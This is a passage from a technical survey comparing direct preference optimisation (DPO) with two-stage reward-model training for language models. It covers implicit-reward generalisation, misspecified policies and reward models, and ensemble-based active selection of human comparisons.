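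The gap between checking and generating also varies by task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Qwen-2 models showed no such gap on the factual questions in Natural Questions. This makes some sense, since a model that hasn't learned a fact can neither state it nor confirm it. The same paper discusses cases in which models generate better than they check. If Swamy and colleagues are right, a separate reward model should help little with such tasks and most with long ones that need planning, such as extended conversations or work by software agents. They made this prediction but did not test it.

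### Why implicit rewards rank responses less well

Other researchers had also found that DPO's implicit reward ranks responses poorly. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reported that it does worse than a separate reward model on unfamiliar data. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO chose the better response in 55.4% of pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a separate reward model of the same size, did so in 70.0%. The two models were trained on different data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward being implicit.

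Swamy and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to the generation-verification gap, since an implicit reward has to learn something as complicated as a policy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the policy's chance of producing a correct answer rises by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). For δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in 10³⁰ attempts, a policy with a perfectly accurate implicit reward could still produce one less than once in 10²⁵ attempts.

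They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Finding one is believed to be hard in general, while checking one is easy. They trained Pythia-1B to tell valid cycles from invalid ones. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the separate reward model 98.0%, although the policy behind the implicit reward never produced a valid cycle. So a model can learn to judge answers without learning to generate them. The theorem only establishes that a good implicit reward can exist, and the experiment covers one artificial task, so DPO could still need more data on natural language.

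Razin and colleagues trace the lower accuracy to the particular words in the training data. A separate reward model computes its score from a hidden representation, the list of numbers with which the network encodes a prompt and response. If only the final layer is trained, one step on a pair changes the score of another response by an amount proportional to

⟨h, h⁺ − h⁻⟩

Here h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the new, preferred and rejected responses. The new response's score rises if it resembles the preferred response more than the rejected one. Representations largely encode meaning, so a preference for one answer carries over to a paraphrase of it.

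An implicit reward can generalise worse than a separate reward model. Suppose annotators prefer "Yes" to "No" as a reply to some prompt. With the representations held fixed, DPO raises the network's output for "Yes" and lowers its output for "No". The outputs for "Sure" and "Never" don't change, so their implicit rewards stay tied. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses, an implicit reward trained this way does no better than chance on tokens that weren't in the training data, while a separate reward model can rank them correctly if the representations are well organised. With longer responses, training can even lower the implicit reward of an answer that means the same as the preferred one.

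In a small experiment, researchers trained a separate reward model and an implicit reward to prefer handwritten replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original replies. On paraphrases, the separate reward model remained perfect, while the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

They then trained both on ordinary preference data, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the chat data, the test of new wording used responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly:

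| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The difference persisted when the researchers removed the reference policy from the implicit reward. This suggests that the reference isn't the main problem, although Swamy and colleagues got a higher likelihood on held-out pairs without it.

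A direct loss's reliance on wording is another reason a separate reward model might help without adding information. Human labels apply to particular sentences, often written by other models, and a direct loss trained on those sentences may do little for an equally good answer in the policy's own words. A reward model can apply the same preference to answers the policy writes, and the direct loss can then train on them. Razin and colleagues suggest reliance on wording as a possible cause of DPO's weaker performance, but they measured how well rewards rank responses and did not train policies on the results.

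This account fits the altered summarisation task that uses ROUGE-L better than the one that uses two-word summaries. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a reward model that judges by meaning should have no advantage, and it had none. Synonyms matter a great deal in two-word summaries, so the reward model should have helped there, but it barely did. Both causes may be at work, and no experiment has yet separated them.

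A separate reward model is not always more accurate than the DPO policy's implicit reward. After training on chat preferences, the implicit reward was about ten percentage points more accurate on mathematics and code, for reasons that Razin and colleagues leave open. A developer who trains a reward model on chat preferences and then uses it to label answers to mathematics problems could therefore get worse labels than the implicit reward would have given.

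## Limited models and limited data: when each route wins

The theorems showing that DPO and two-stage training are equivalent assume that the networks can represent what they have to learn. In practice, the policy, the reward model or both may be unable to. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues) analyzes each case, first with unlimited preference data and then with limited data.

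Realisability fails, and the model is misspecified, when no setting of a network's weights can reproduce the true reward or the best policy. Shi and colleagues judge each final policy by the KL-penalised objective, using the true reward instead of a learned one. They assume that two-stage training finds the best-fitting reward model and then the best policy for that model that the network can represent.

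| | Reward model adequate | Reward model too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy adequate | Both routes reach the best policy | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| Policy too weak | Two-stage training does at least as well, sometimes better | Either can win |

### Two adequate models and the PILAF sampler

With two adequate models the routes end at the same policy but take different paths. The reason lies in how each one weighs a pair. Let Δ* be the true difference in reward between two responses and Δ the difference in implicit reward. DPO's gradient on the pair is proportional to σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ). The gradient of the penalised objective, averaged over pairs from the current policy, is proportional to Δ* − Δ. When the two differences are close,

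σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ) ≈ σ′(Δ) · (Δ* − Δ)

The slope σ′(Δ) is small when Δ is large, so DPO gives too little weight to pairs on which the policy already has a strong preference.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, correct for this by choosing which pairs annotators see. Their sampler draws a pair with probability proportional to π_θ(y) · π_θ(y′) / σ′(Δ), which cancels the slope. This is easier than it looks, because 1/σ′(Δ) equals 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ). The constant 2 corresponds to sampling both responses from the current policy. The other two terms correspond to drawing one response from a policy pushed further from the reference and the other from a policy pulled back towards it:

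π_θ^(1+β) · π_ref^(−β) and π_θ^(1−β) · π_ref^β, each rescaled to add up to 1

PILAF mixes the two kinds of pair. If two pairs are equally likely under ordinary sampling, PILAF draws the one with an implicit reward difference of 3 in its responses 5.5 times as often as the one with no difference.

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B using one reward model both to label pairs in place of human annotators and to measure the results. The PILAF sampler produced policies with higher reward and lower KL divergence than the other samplers they tried, and in iterative DPO it cut annotation and computing costs by more than 40%. But PILAF makes little difference at low β. Shi and colleagues found it so close to ordinary online sampling at β = 0.1 that they used ordinary online sampling in their own experiments. They also prove that PILAF's approximation gets worse as rewards grow or if the policy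 fits them badly.

### When the policy is too weak

In a simple example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 12, 12 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β is 1. The best policy splits nearly all its probability between A and B. But the policy network has only one adjustable number, x, between −4 and 4. It multiplies A's reference probability by e^(x/2) and B's by e^(−x/2), then rescales all three probabilities to add up to 1. The network can therefore favour A or B over C, but not both.

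Two-stage training learns the rewards and then picks the best available compromise, a policy that favors one of the good responses. At x = 4, this policy assigns probabilities of 0.87 to A, 0.02 to B and 0.12 to C. Its objective is 9.9, compared with 8 for the reference policy.

DPO stays at x = 0, so it learns nothing. Comparisons between A and C push x up, comparisons between B and C push it down equally hard, and annotators split evenly between A and B. These effects cancel exactly, so more data doesn't help. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with the PILAF sampler, which collects fresh data during training, also returns to x = 0, wherever in the range it starts.

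This result is also a problem for systems that learn a reward model and then train the policy with DPO. A perfect reward model would label these pairs just as the annotators do, so DPO would get stuck at the same point. The problem comes from DPO's loss. The distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues, which is also supervised, avoids it if the pairs come from the current policy. Its expected gradient is then a constant multiple of the gradient of the penalised objective, with the sampling distribution held fixed at each step. Shi and colleagues used this loss instead of PPO in their experiments because it was more stable. To avoid the problem, the loss needs both the reward scores and fresh samples. On a fixed dataset with equal numbers of all three pairs, it would also settle at x = 0.

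### When the reward model is too weak

DPO can also do better on the same three responses. Suppose the policy can set each probability freely, but the reward model must score C as the average of A and B, so it can't score both above C. Its best fit to the comparisons gives all three the same score, and the second stage leaves the policy at the reference, with an objective of 8. DPO, which doesn't have this restriction, gives A and B about half the probability each and C about three in a million, for an objective of 11.6.

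Sampling more responses wouldn't improve the two-stage system, because its reward model would score every new pair as a tie. The system needs a more flexible reward model or direct training on the human labels.

### When both are too weak

If neither the policy model nor the reward model is adequate, the route that learns more accurate rewards usually has the advantage. This is because DPO's policy is the best available for its own implicit reward, and two-stage training finds the best available policy for its reward model. But Shi and colleagues construct examples showing that either route can win, regardless of which model is more flexible. In one example, a more flexible reward model leads to a worse policy because it doubles the size of the rewards, which moves the policy further from the reference than the true rewards justify.

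If the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, two-stage training and offline DPO give the same result, and online DPO can do better than both. An example is the earlier policy with one adjustable number, with the rewards changed to 24 for A, 12 for B and 0 for C. With equal numbers of each pair, offline DPO converges to x = 1.5, where the objective is 15.6, and a reward model with the same limits leads to the same policy. Online DPO reaches x = 4 and an objective of 20.3, because as A becomes more common, the policy rarely produces the pair of B and C, the only comparison that kept x low.

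The comparison slightly favors online DPO, which gets new labels from annotators throughout training, while the reward model learns once from the reference policy's responses. A two-stage system that collected new labels and refitted its reward model might also improve.

### Why the policy has more to learn

For language models, a weak policy is probably a more common problem than a weak reward model, because a direct loss has to fit the Q-function, which accounts for everything that could follow each token. The best policy chooses a token y_t with probability proportional to

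π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens) · exp(q(y_t) / β)

If y_t ends the response, q(y_t) is the reward. Otherwise it is

q(y_t) = β log E[exp(q(s) / β)]

where s is the next token, drawn from the reference policy. The Q-function, q, is a kind of value function, a measure of how good the prospects are after a given choice.

The value depends on the reference policy as well as on the reward. Suppose β is 1, and an opening can lead to a good ending with a reward of 2 or a bad one with a reward of 0. If the reference policy reaches the good ending 10% of the time, the opening has a value of log(0.1e² + 0.9) = 0.49. If it reaches the good ending half the time, the value is 1.43. The reward function is identical in both cases, so the reward model's learning target stays the same while DPO's changes.

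Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. This would help explain why a small reward model often works well enough, as InstructGPT's did.

### Learning from a limited number of pairs

The value function can also make DPO need more data, even if both networks are adequate. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the response, and only k of the weights are nonzero. People choosing a phone, for example, may care about its price and a few other things. If every response were a single token, the reward model and the policy would have to learn the same weights and would need the same amount of data.

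Shi and colleagues therefore constructed a task with two-token responses. They chose the features so that the value of the second token depends on all d features of the first. The reward model still has only k non-zero weights to find for the first token, while the policy generally has d. With n preference pairs, the average squared error in reward differences is of order

- k log d / n for reward learning
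- d / n for DPO

With d = 1,000 and k = 50, the numerators are 345 and 1,000, so ignoring constants, DPO needs about 2.9 times as many pairs to reach the same error. The 5% ratio of k to d is plausible, since in earlier work that Shi and colleagues cite, a reward model trained on frozen features worked well using only 4.2% to 7.5% of them.

The theorem is weaker than this calculation suggests. In the constructed dataset, the second token of every response repeats the first, and the learner already knows the weights for the second token. The better rate also requires finding the best set of k features, and there are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 features from 1,000. A practical method that penalises large weights is only guaranteed an error of order √(k log d / n), which at 10,000 pairs is 0.19, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The proof that DPO can't have a lower error rate than d / n also requires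 at least on the order of d² pairs, or a million. The practical method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it beats DPO.

### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues also tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from a dataset about safe answers and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They then weakened each model by freezing part of it, and compared two-stage training with online DPO over three random seeds:

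| Condition | How they created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both adequate | Full policy, true reward multiplied by 0.4, 1 or 4 | Two-stage training pulled clearly ahead as the rewards grew |
| Weak policy | Froze the first half of the network's blocks | Two-stage training won |
| Weak reward model | Trained only the last block and the scoring layer | DPO won |
| Both weak | Did both | DPO won |

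The results match the theory, but the tests in the second and third rows also gave one method better information. In the test with a weak policy, the two-stage system used the true reward instead of learning one. In the test with a weak reward model, that model learned from a fixed preference dataset, while online DPO took its labels from the true reward. DPO's win could therefore be due to better labels as well as the reward model's limited capacity.

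In another experiment, the researchers varied the amount of data, training a reward model and a DPO policy on the same 1,000 to 9,000 pairs. They used one set of labels for which answer was better and another for which was safer. Every model ranked at least 85% of its training pairs correctly. On both sets of labels, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. This test is more convincing because both methods had the same information.

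Shi and colleagues also cite larger studies by other groups, including two with Llama and Tulu 2 models in which two-stage training beat DPO when the reward signal was good. They attribute DPO's win over PPO on film reviews in the original DPO paper to a weak reward model. This explanation is less persuasive, because DPO also won on that task when PPO had the true reward.

### DPO as a misspecified estimator

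The example with a weak policy depended on a perfect balance between A and B. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO can produce a policy worse than the one it started with. They explain that DPO looks for the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those its policy network can express. Closeness depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset. If the network can express the true reward, DPO finds it whatever the mix of pairs. Otherwise, the errors DPO makes depend on the mix.

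In their example, A has a reward of 1, B has 2 and C has 0. The policy again has one adjustable number, which raises A as it lowers B. The table gives the policy that DPO finds with unlimited, perfectly accurate Bradley-Terry labels and β at 1:

| Pairs in the dataset | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Almost all A and C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
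| Equal numbers of each pair | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Almost all A and B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |

If most comparisons are between A and C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C, but raising A's probability lowers that of B, the best response. B ends up the least likely of the three, and the policy is worse than before training. Poor coverage isn't the cause, since the reference policy produces each response a third of the time. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model can't end below the reference policy's average reward, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option.

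Their repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset:

L_Aux = −E[log σ(βρ + δ⁺ − δ⁻)] + λ · ‖average of δ · ∇ log π_ref‖²

The offsets account for the part of the preferences that the policy can't express. Without the second term, they could account for everything, and the policy would learn nothing. That term restricts the offsets to changes in reward that leave the best available policy the same, at least while the policy stays near the reference. In the example, this means A and B must have equal offsets. Offsets of 1.5 for A and B and 0 for C then fit all three comparisons exactly, if the policy also shifts from A towards B. The result no longer depends on which pair is most common.

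AuxDPO needs two extra numbers per training pair and no reward model. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly. Accuracy rose to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions instead raised accuracy to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. In further tests, AuxDPO's advantage was particularly large when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as expected from the diagnosis.

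These experiments don't include two-stage training, so they can't show whether AuxDPO matches it. The offsets might also help by absorbing label errors, which would improve DPO even with an adequate policy. The theory covers only high values of β, which keep the policy close to the reference.

### How to tell which limit applies

A few experiments can help a developer narrow down which of these cases applies to a given model and dataset. The most useful first experiment is to train a reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs and compare how well their rewards rank pairs that neither has seen. Accuracy on the training pairs is a poor guide. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* found that the two fit their training data about equally well, even though the separate reward model did better on new data. The test pairs should include responses from the current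 policy, since the reward model will have to score such responses.

If one reward is clearly better, the next step is to find out why by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Result | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train more of the policy's weights, or use a larger policy | DPO improves markedly | Policy too weak |
| Use a larger reward model | It ranks unseen pairs more accurately | Reward model too weak |
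| Add preference pairs | The difference between the two rewards shrinks | Too little data |
| Change how often each kind of pair appears | DPO comes to favour different answers | Policy too weak, or no set of scores fits the preferences |

These tests follow from the theory, but nobody has yet checked how reliably they identify the cause. Two limits can also occur together. For example, a larger policy may remove one problem but need more data.

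*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that two-stage training is easier to repair after such tests. If the resulting policy favours a worse response, either the reward model is inaccurate or the KL penalty is too strong, and a developer can adjust each separately. A policy trained with DPO can also favour worse responses while the usual training statistics look normal.

The remaining possibility in the table is that no set of scores fits the preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a larger network can't fix this for DPO, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model has the same restriction. The analysis suggests a test on three responses to one prompt. If annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires them to prefer A to C 69% of the time.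 If they prefer A to C only 60% of the time, the model can't fit their preferences, even though the ranking is consistent. The test needs many labels per pair, since even 100 leave a standard error of about five percentage points.

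## Choosing which responses to have compared

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that collecting 100,000 human comparisons at five minutes each would take about four years of full-time work. Some comparisons are more informative than others, so using a reward model's uncertainty to choose them could avoid the need for many of them.

### Preference collection as a dueling bandit

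In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and gets information only about the options it tries. In a contextual dueling bandit, each round begins with some context, the learner picks two options, and the only feedback is which one won. Liu and colleagues use this framework in their 2024 work on SEA (Sample-Efficient Alignment) to describe how language models learn from preferences:

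1. A prompt arrives.
2. The system chooses two different responses, y and y′.
3. An annotator compares them and returns one label.
4. The system updates its reward model, its policy or both.

OAIF fits this description, as it samples both responses from the current policy. Choosing pairs this way is passive exploration. In active exploration, the system generates more responses than it needs and picks two whose comparison should be useful.

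Regret measures how much worse the chosen responses are than the best one available, y*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the regret of one round is

R = r(x, y*) − (r(x, y) + r(x, y′)) / 2

If the best response has a reward of 2 and the system shows responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the regret is 1.5. The regret is zero only if both responses are as good as the best one.

Liu and colleagues also define regret without rewards, as P(y* beats y) + P(y* beats y′) − 1. This definition still requires a best response, y*, which doesn't exist if preferences form a cycle. The goal can then be a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. In a cycle of three responses with equal margins, that policy gives each response a probability of one third.

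### Live users and paid annotators

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user came for help, so both answers should be good. A system that learns this way should keep its cumulative regret low, which is the total amount by which its answers fall short of the best possible ones over all rounds. It has to balance exploring responses it is uncertain about against exploiting those it already expects to be good.

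Paid annotators don't need the responses they compare, so a poor response does no harm if comparing it is informative. The developer who hires them wants the best final policy for a given number of labels, a goal bandit researchers call best-arm identification. Aiming for low regret can even hinder this, because a system that keeps comparing two responses it already rates highly may take a long time to discover a better one.

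### How an ensemble represents uncertainty

A single reward model can predict that a response will win 50% of the time for two reasons. Annotators may be evenly split, in which case another label would add little information. Or the model may have been trained on too few similar comparisons, in which case another label could change its prediction a lot. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

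An ensemble reward model helps distinguish disagreement among annotators from a lack of evidence in the labels. A common design keeps a pretrained language model frozen and trains several small networks, called heads, on top of it. Each head turns the language model's representation of a prompt and response into a score. The heads learn from the same labels but start from different random weights, and a penalty keeps each one near its starting point. The heads make similar predictions where the labels provide strong evidence, and their predictions vary elsewhere because of their different starting points. If three heads all predict a 0.5 probability that an annotator will prefer the first of two responses, annotators are probably split. Predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 instead mean that the labels don't provide enough evidence to determine the probability.

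Only differences between scores matter, so it is safer to measure how much the heads' predicted probabilities vary than how much their scores vary. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, also adds a training penalty that keeps each head's scores centred on zero.

The ensemble stands in for a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible reward function given the labels so far. Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933, draws one reward function from the posterior and chooses the option with the highest reward under it. With an ensemble, the system picks one member at random and chooses the response it scores highest, so the chance of choosing a response is the share of members that rank it first. Early in training, the members rank different responses first, so the system explores. As labels accumulate and the members converge,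 it increasingly chooses the same good responses.

In practice, the system samples a set of candidates from the policy and applies the rule to those.

### Three ways to choose a pair

Suppose an ensemble of three members scores three candidate responses:

| Member | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Average | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Double Thompson sampling draws a member separately for each response and repeats the second draw until the two responses differ. Members 1 and 3 rank A first and member 2 ranks C first, so the pair is always A and C. The method never chooses B because no member ranks it first.

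Another rule uses Thompson sampling for the first response only, then picks the partner for which the members' predictions vary most. Suppose the first draw gives A. The members' predicted chances that A beats B are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.62, and their predicted chances that A beats C are 0.88, 0.23 and 0.95. The predictions for C vary more, so C is the partner. If the first draw gives C, which happens a third of the time, the partner is B. Liu and colleagues recommend double Thompson sampling for live users and this rule for paid annotators.

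Pure uncertainty sampling, or infomax, picks the pair with the most varied predictions out of all pairs. Here that is B and C, so it leaves out A, the response with the highest average score.

To see how much each comparison helps, suppose that one of the three members is exactly right and that each is equally likely to be that member. Without another label, choosing A as the best response has a two-thirds chance of being correct.

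| Pair | Predicted chance that the first wins | Standard deviation | Chance of finding the best response after one label | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.73, 0.73, 0.62 | 0.06 | 67% | 0.82 |
| A and C | 0.88, 0.23, 0.95 | 0.40 | 87% | 1.02 |
| B and C | 0.73, 0.10, 0.92 | 0.43 | 85% | 1.43 |

A system that used only the average scores would compare A with B. That pair has the lowest regret, but A remains the best guess whichever response wins. Comparing B with C is nearly as informative as comparing A with C, because both labels mostly help to determine how good C is. But the B–C pair has much higher regret and provides no comparison involving A for a direct loss to use.

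Infomax can waste more labels when there are many candidates. If the members agree that 50 responses are poor but disagree about their order, infomax may use labels to rank them. Thompson sampling ignores these responses because none is likely to be the best. Liu and colleagues later compared all three rules while also training a policy.

### The first large label savings

An early Google DeepMind study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), simulated the collection of up to about 40,000 comparisons. For each prompt, the small language model Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate responses, and a selection rule chose two of them. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro stood in for human annotators and drew each label at random from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. The system updated its own reward model, an ensemble of ten heads on top of Gemini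 Nano, after every 32 comparisons.

They tested four rules: passive sampling, infomax, double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration. Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and chooses responses with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the response's score and a lower τ favours high scores more strongly. To measure progress, they used the current reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, then used the simulator to compare each pick with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano.

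Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000 labels. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest this is because it selects for information even when that information doesn't help find good responses. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule they found that used no uncertainty estimate, but it needed many more labels than double Thompson sampling.

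The savings appeared to grow with the amount of data, and the researchers speculate that with billions of interactions the savings could reach several orders of magnitude. The experiment gives little support for this. Every method's win rate seemed to level off, and the researchers say the trend in savings is not conclusive.

The policy also never changed. Gemini Nano generated all the candidates, and the reward model only chose among them. A response that Gemini Nano produces once in 10,000 samples has about a 1% chance of being among 100 candidates, however accurately the reward model would score it. Liu and colleagues found that their version of this design stopped improving once its reward model converged. Their own system also trains the policy with a direct loss, and a 2026 system from Google DeepMind trains it with a policy gradient.

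Liu and colleagues also object that double Thompson sampling suits live users, because it tries to choose two good responses, but Dwaracherla and colleagues judged it only by the quality of the final system, which is the goal with paid annotators. A rule designed for that goal might have saved even more labels.

### Guarantees for neural reward models

Early theory on choosing comparisons usually assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network instead. Its algorithm, Neural-ADB, chooses the prompt as well as the responses. It picks the prompt that has a pair of responses whose features differ in a way that earlier comparisons covered poorly. The first response it chooses has the highest predicted reward, and the second maximizes the sum of predicted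 reward and an uncertainty bonus. Another version replaces the bonus with a random draw, as in Thompson sampling.

The guarantee concerns the worst prompt. It limits the difference in reward between the best response to that prompt and the one the learned policy chooses. Ignoring logarithms, the limit shrinks in proportion to

√(d / T)

where T is the number of comparisons and d is roughly the number of independent ways in which responses vary. If d stays the same, halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons. A second guarantee, for live users, shows that cumulative regret grows in proportion to √T, so the average regret per comparison falls towards zero.

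These results assume a very wide network, a finite set of responses and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also require the comparisons to keep covering every direction in which the features vary, and a selection rule that concentrates on good responses may not ensure this. Large differences in reward also weaken the guarantee, because comparisons with an obvious winner reveal little about the size of the difference. If rewards can differ by 5 points, the main term in the bound is about 38 times as large as when all responses are nearly equal.

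Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on three artificial reward functions, with ten options per round and 20 features per option. The version with the uncertainty bonus had the smallest worst-case difference on two of the functions and lower average regret than the other methods on all three. The experiments didn't use a language model, so they support the mathematics but don't show how many labels the method would save in practice.

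Worst-case guarantees can also be too pessimistic for an easy problem. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bounds the number of labels according to how hard the particular problem is, and gives a simpler greedy rule for practical use.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Ensemble members can agree and still be wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a shared part, c, and an individual part, u. If these parts are independent and there are J members, then

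- the variance of the average score's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- the expected disagreement is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The second formula does not include the shared part. With ten members, a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1, the disagreement is 0.09, but the error in the average score has a variance of 1.01. With no shared error and an individual variance of 1, the disagreement rises to 0.9, but the error variance falls to 0.1.

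Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on an ensemble's scores alone can reveal an error that all its members share. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, the ensemble's scores are identical to those an accurate ensemble would give if people really did like long answers that much. Only outside evidence, such as new human labels, can distinguish the two cases.

A rule that selects responses based on disagreement may not collect that evidence. In the worked example, all three members score A above B. Even if annotators would prefer B, double Thompson sampling gives no reason to compare the two, whereas random selection would compare them a third of the time. Labels for other prompts might eventually correct the scores, but a developer can't rely on this.

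Heads on a single frozen language model are especially likely to share errors. If the model represents two responses identically, each head scores them equally, so the heads can't disagree about which is better, however many labels are collected. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles resisted over-optimisation better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but even then all members shared some errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that averaging can't remove errors that members inherit from a common base model.

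A different kind of ensemble won't necessarily help. *RewardUQ* compared small heads, larger adapters, random dropout and a Bayesian method, and none was consistently the best. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Small heads worked much better on a model already trained as a reward model than on a general-purpose one. The comparison measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so it doesn't show which method would need the fewest labels.

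### Noisy human labels

Gleave and Irving tested ensemble-based selection on real human labels two years before the Gemini Nano experiments and found no benefit. They trained reward models with 417 million parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. At each step, they chose one of 16 existing pairs to label, up to a total of 4,096. Thompson sampling, choosing the pair with the most disagreement within the ensemble, and choosing the pair with a predicted preference closest to 50% all did about as well as random selection.

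To find out why, they trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. They suspect the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Choosing pairs near 50% has a different problem: it favours pairs on which annotators disagree.

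Several differences might explain why Dwaracherla and colleagues got such different results. Their rules could choose from 4,950 possible pairs per prompt instead of 16 existing ones. They also judged the reward model by the response it ranked highest, whereas Gleave and Irving measured its accuracy on ordinary pairs. A rule that concentrates labels on the best responses has an advantage only on the first measure. Noise alone can't explain the difference, because the simulated annotator was noisy too, giving the same label twice only 62% of the time.

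But the simulator's noise followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and real annotators' noise may not. In simulated control tasks, the active method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) often learned efficiently from artificial labels, but with crowd-sourced human labels no active method beat its random counterpart. Informative comparisons can also be harder to answer, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, so selecting them may itself make the labels noisier.

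### Pairs that teach the reward model but not the policy

A comparison can be useful for learning rewards and still be poor training data for a direct loss. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected responses from 30 open models and used an ensemble to choose one pair per prompt. A language model labelled the pairs. They then trained a new reward model and a new DPO policy, each with 8 billion parameters, on the resulting dataset. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy:

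| Selection rule | DPO policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |

Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs the response that one randomly drawn ensemble member scores highest with the response that another scores lowest. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random ones. Ordinary double Thompson sampling also found good responses but usually paired them with each other. This is some of the clearest evidence that the gap in quality within a pair matters for DPO, a point on which earlier studies disagreed. The result depends partly on the loss, since random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better with IPO when the dataset was large.

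Infomax produced the worst policy in the table, but its reward model was at least as good as the one from random selection. This suggests another use for a separate reward model. A system could have people label the pairs that would most improve the reward model, then use its scores to build pairs with a wide reward gap for the direct loss. Melikidze and colleagues didn't test this combination, and they trained each policy only after collecting all the data.

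Random pairs may also be hard to improve on when they come from a capable policy. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO. They found that active selection made almost no difference to win rates and made each round take about 20 times as long. Their selection method relied on the policy's own probabilities, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from an ensemble. Active selection did help when Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness, where training was unstable. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points with two of the judges. Accuracy barely changed with active selection.

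## Exploration inside the direct loss

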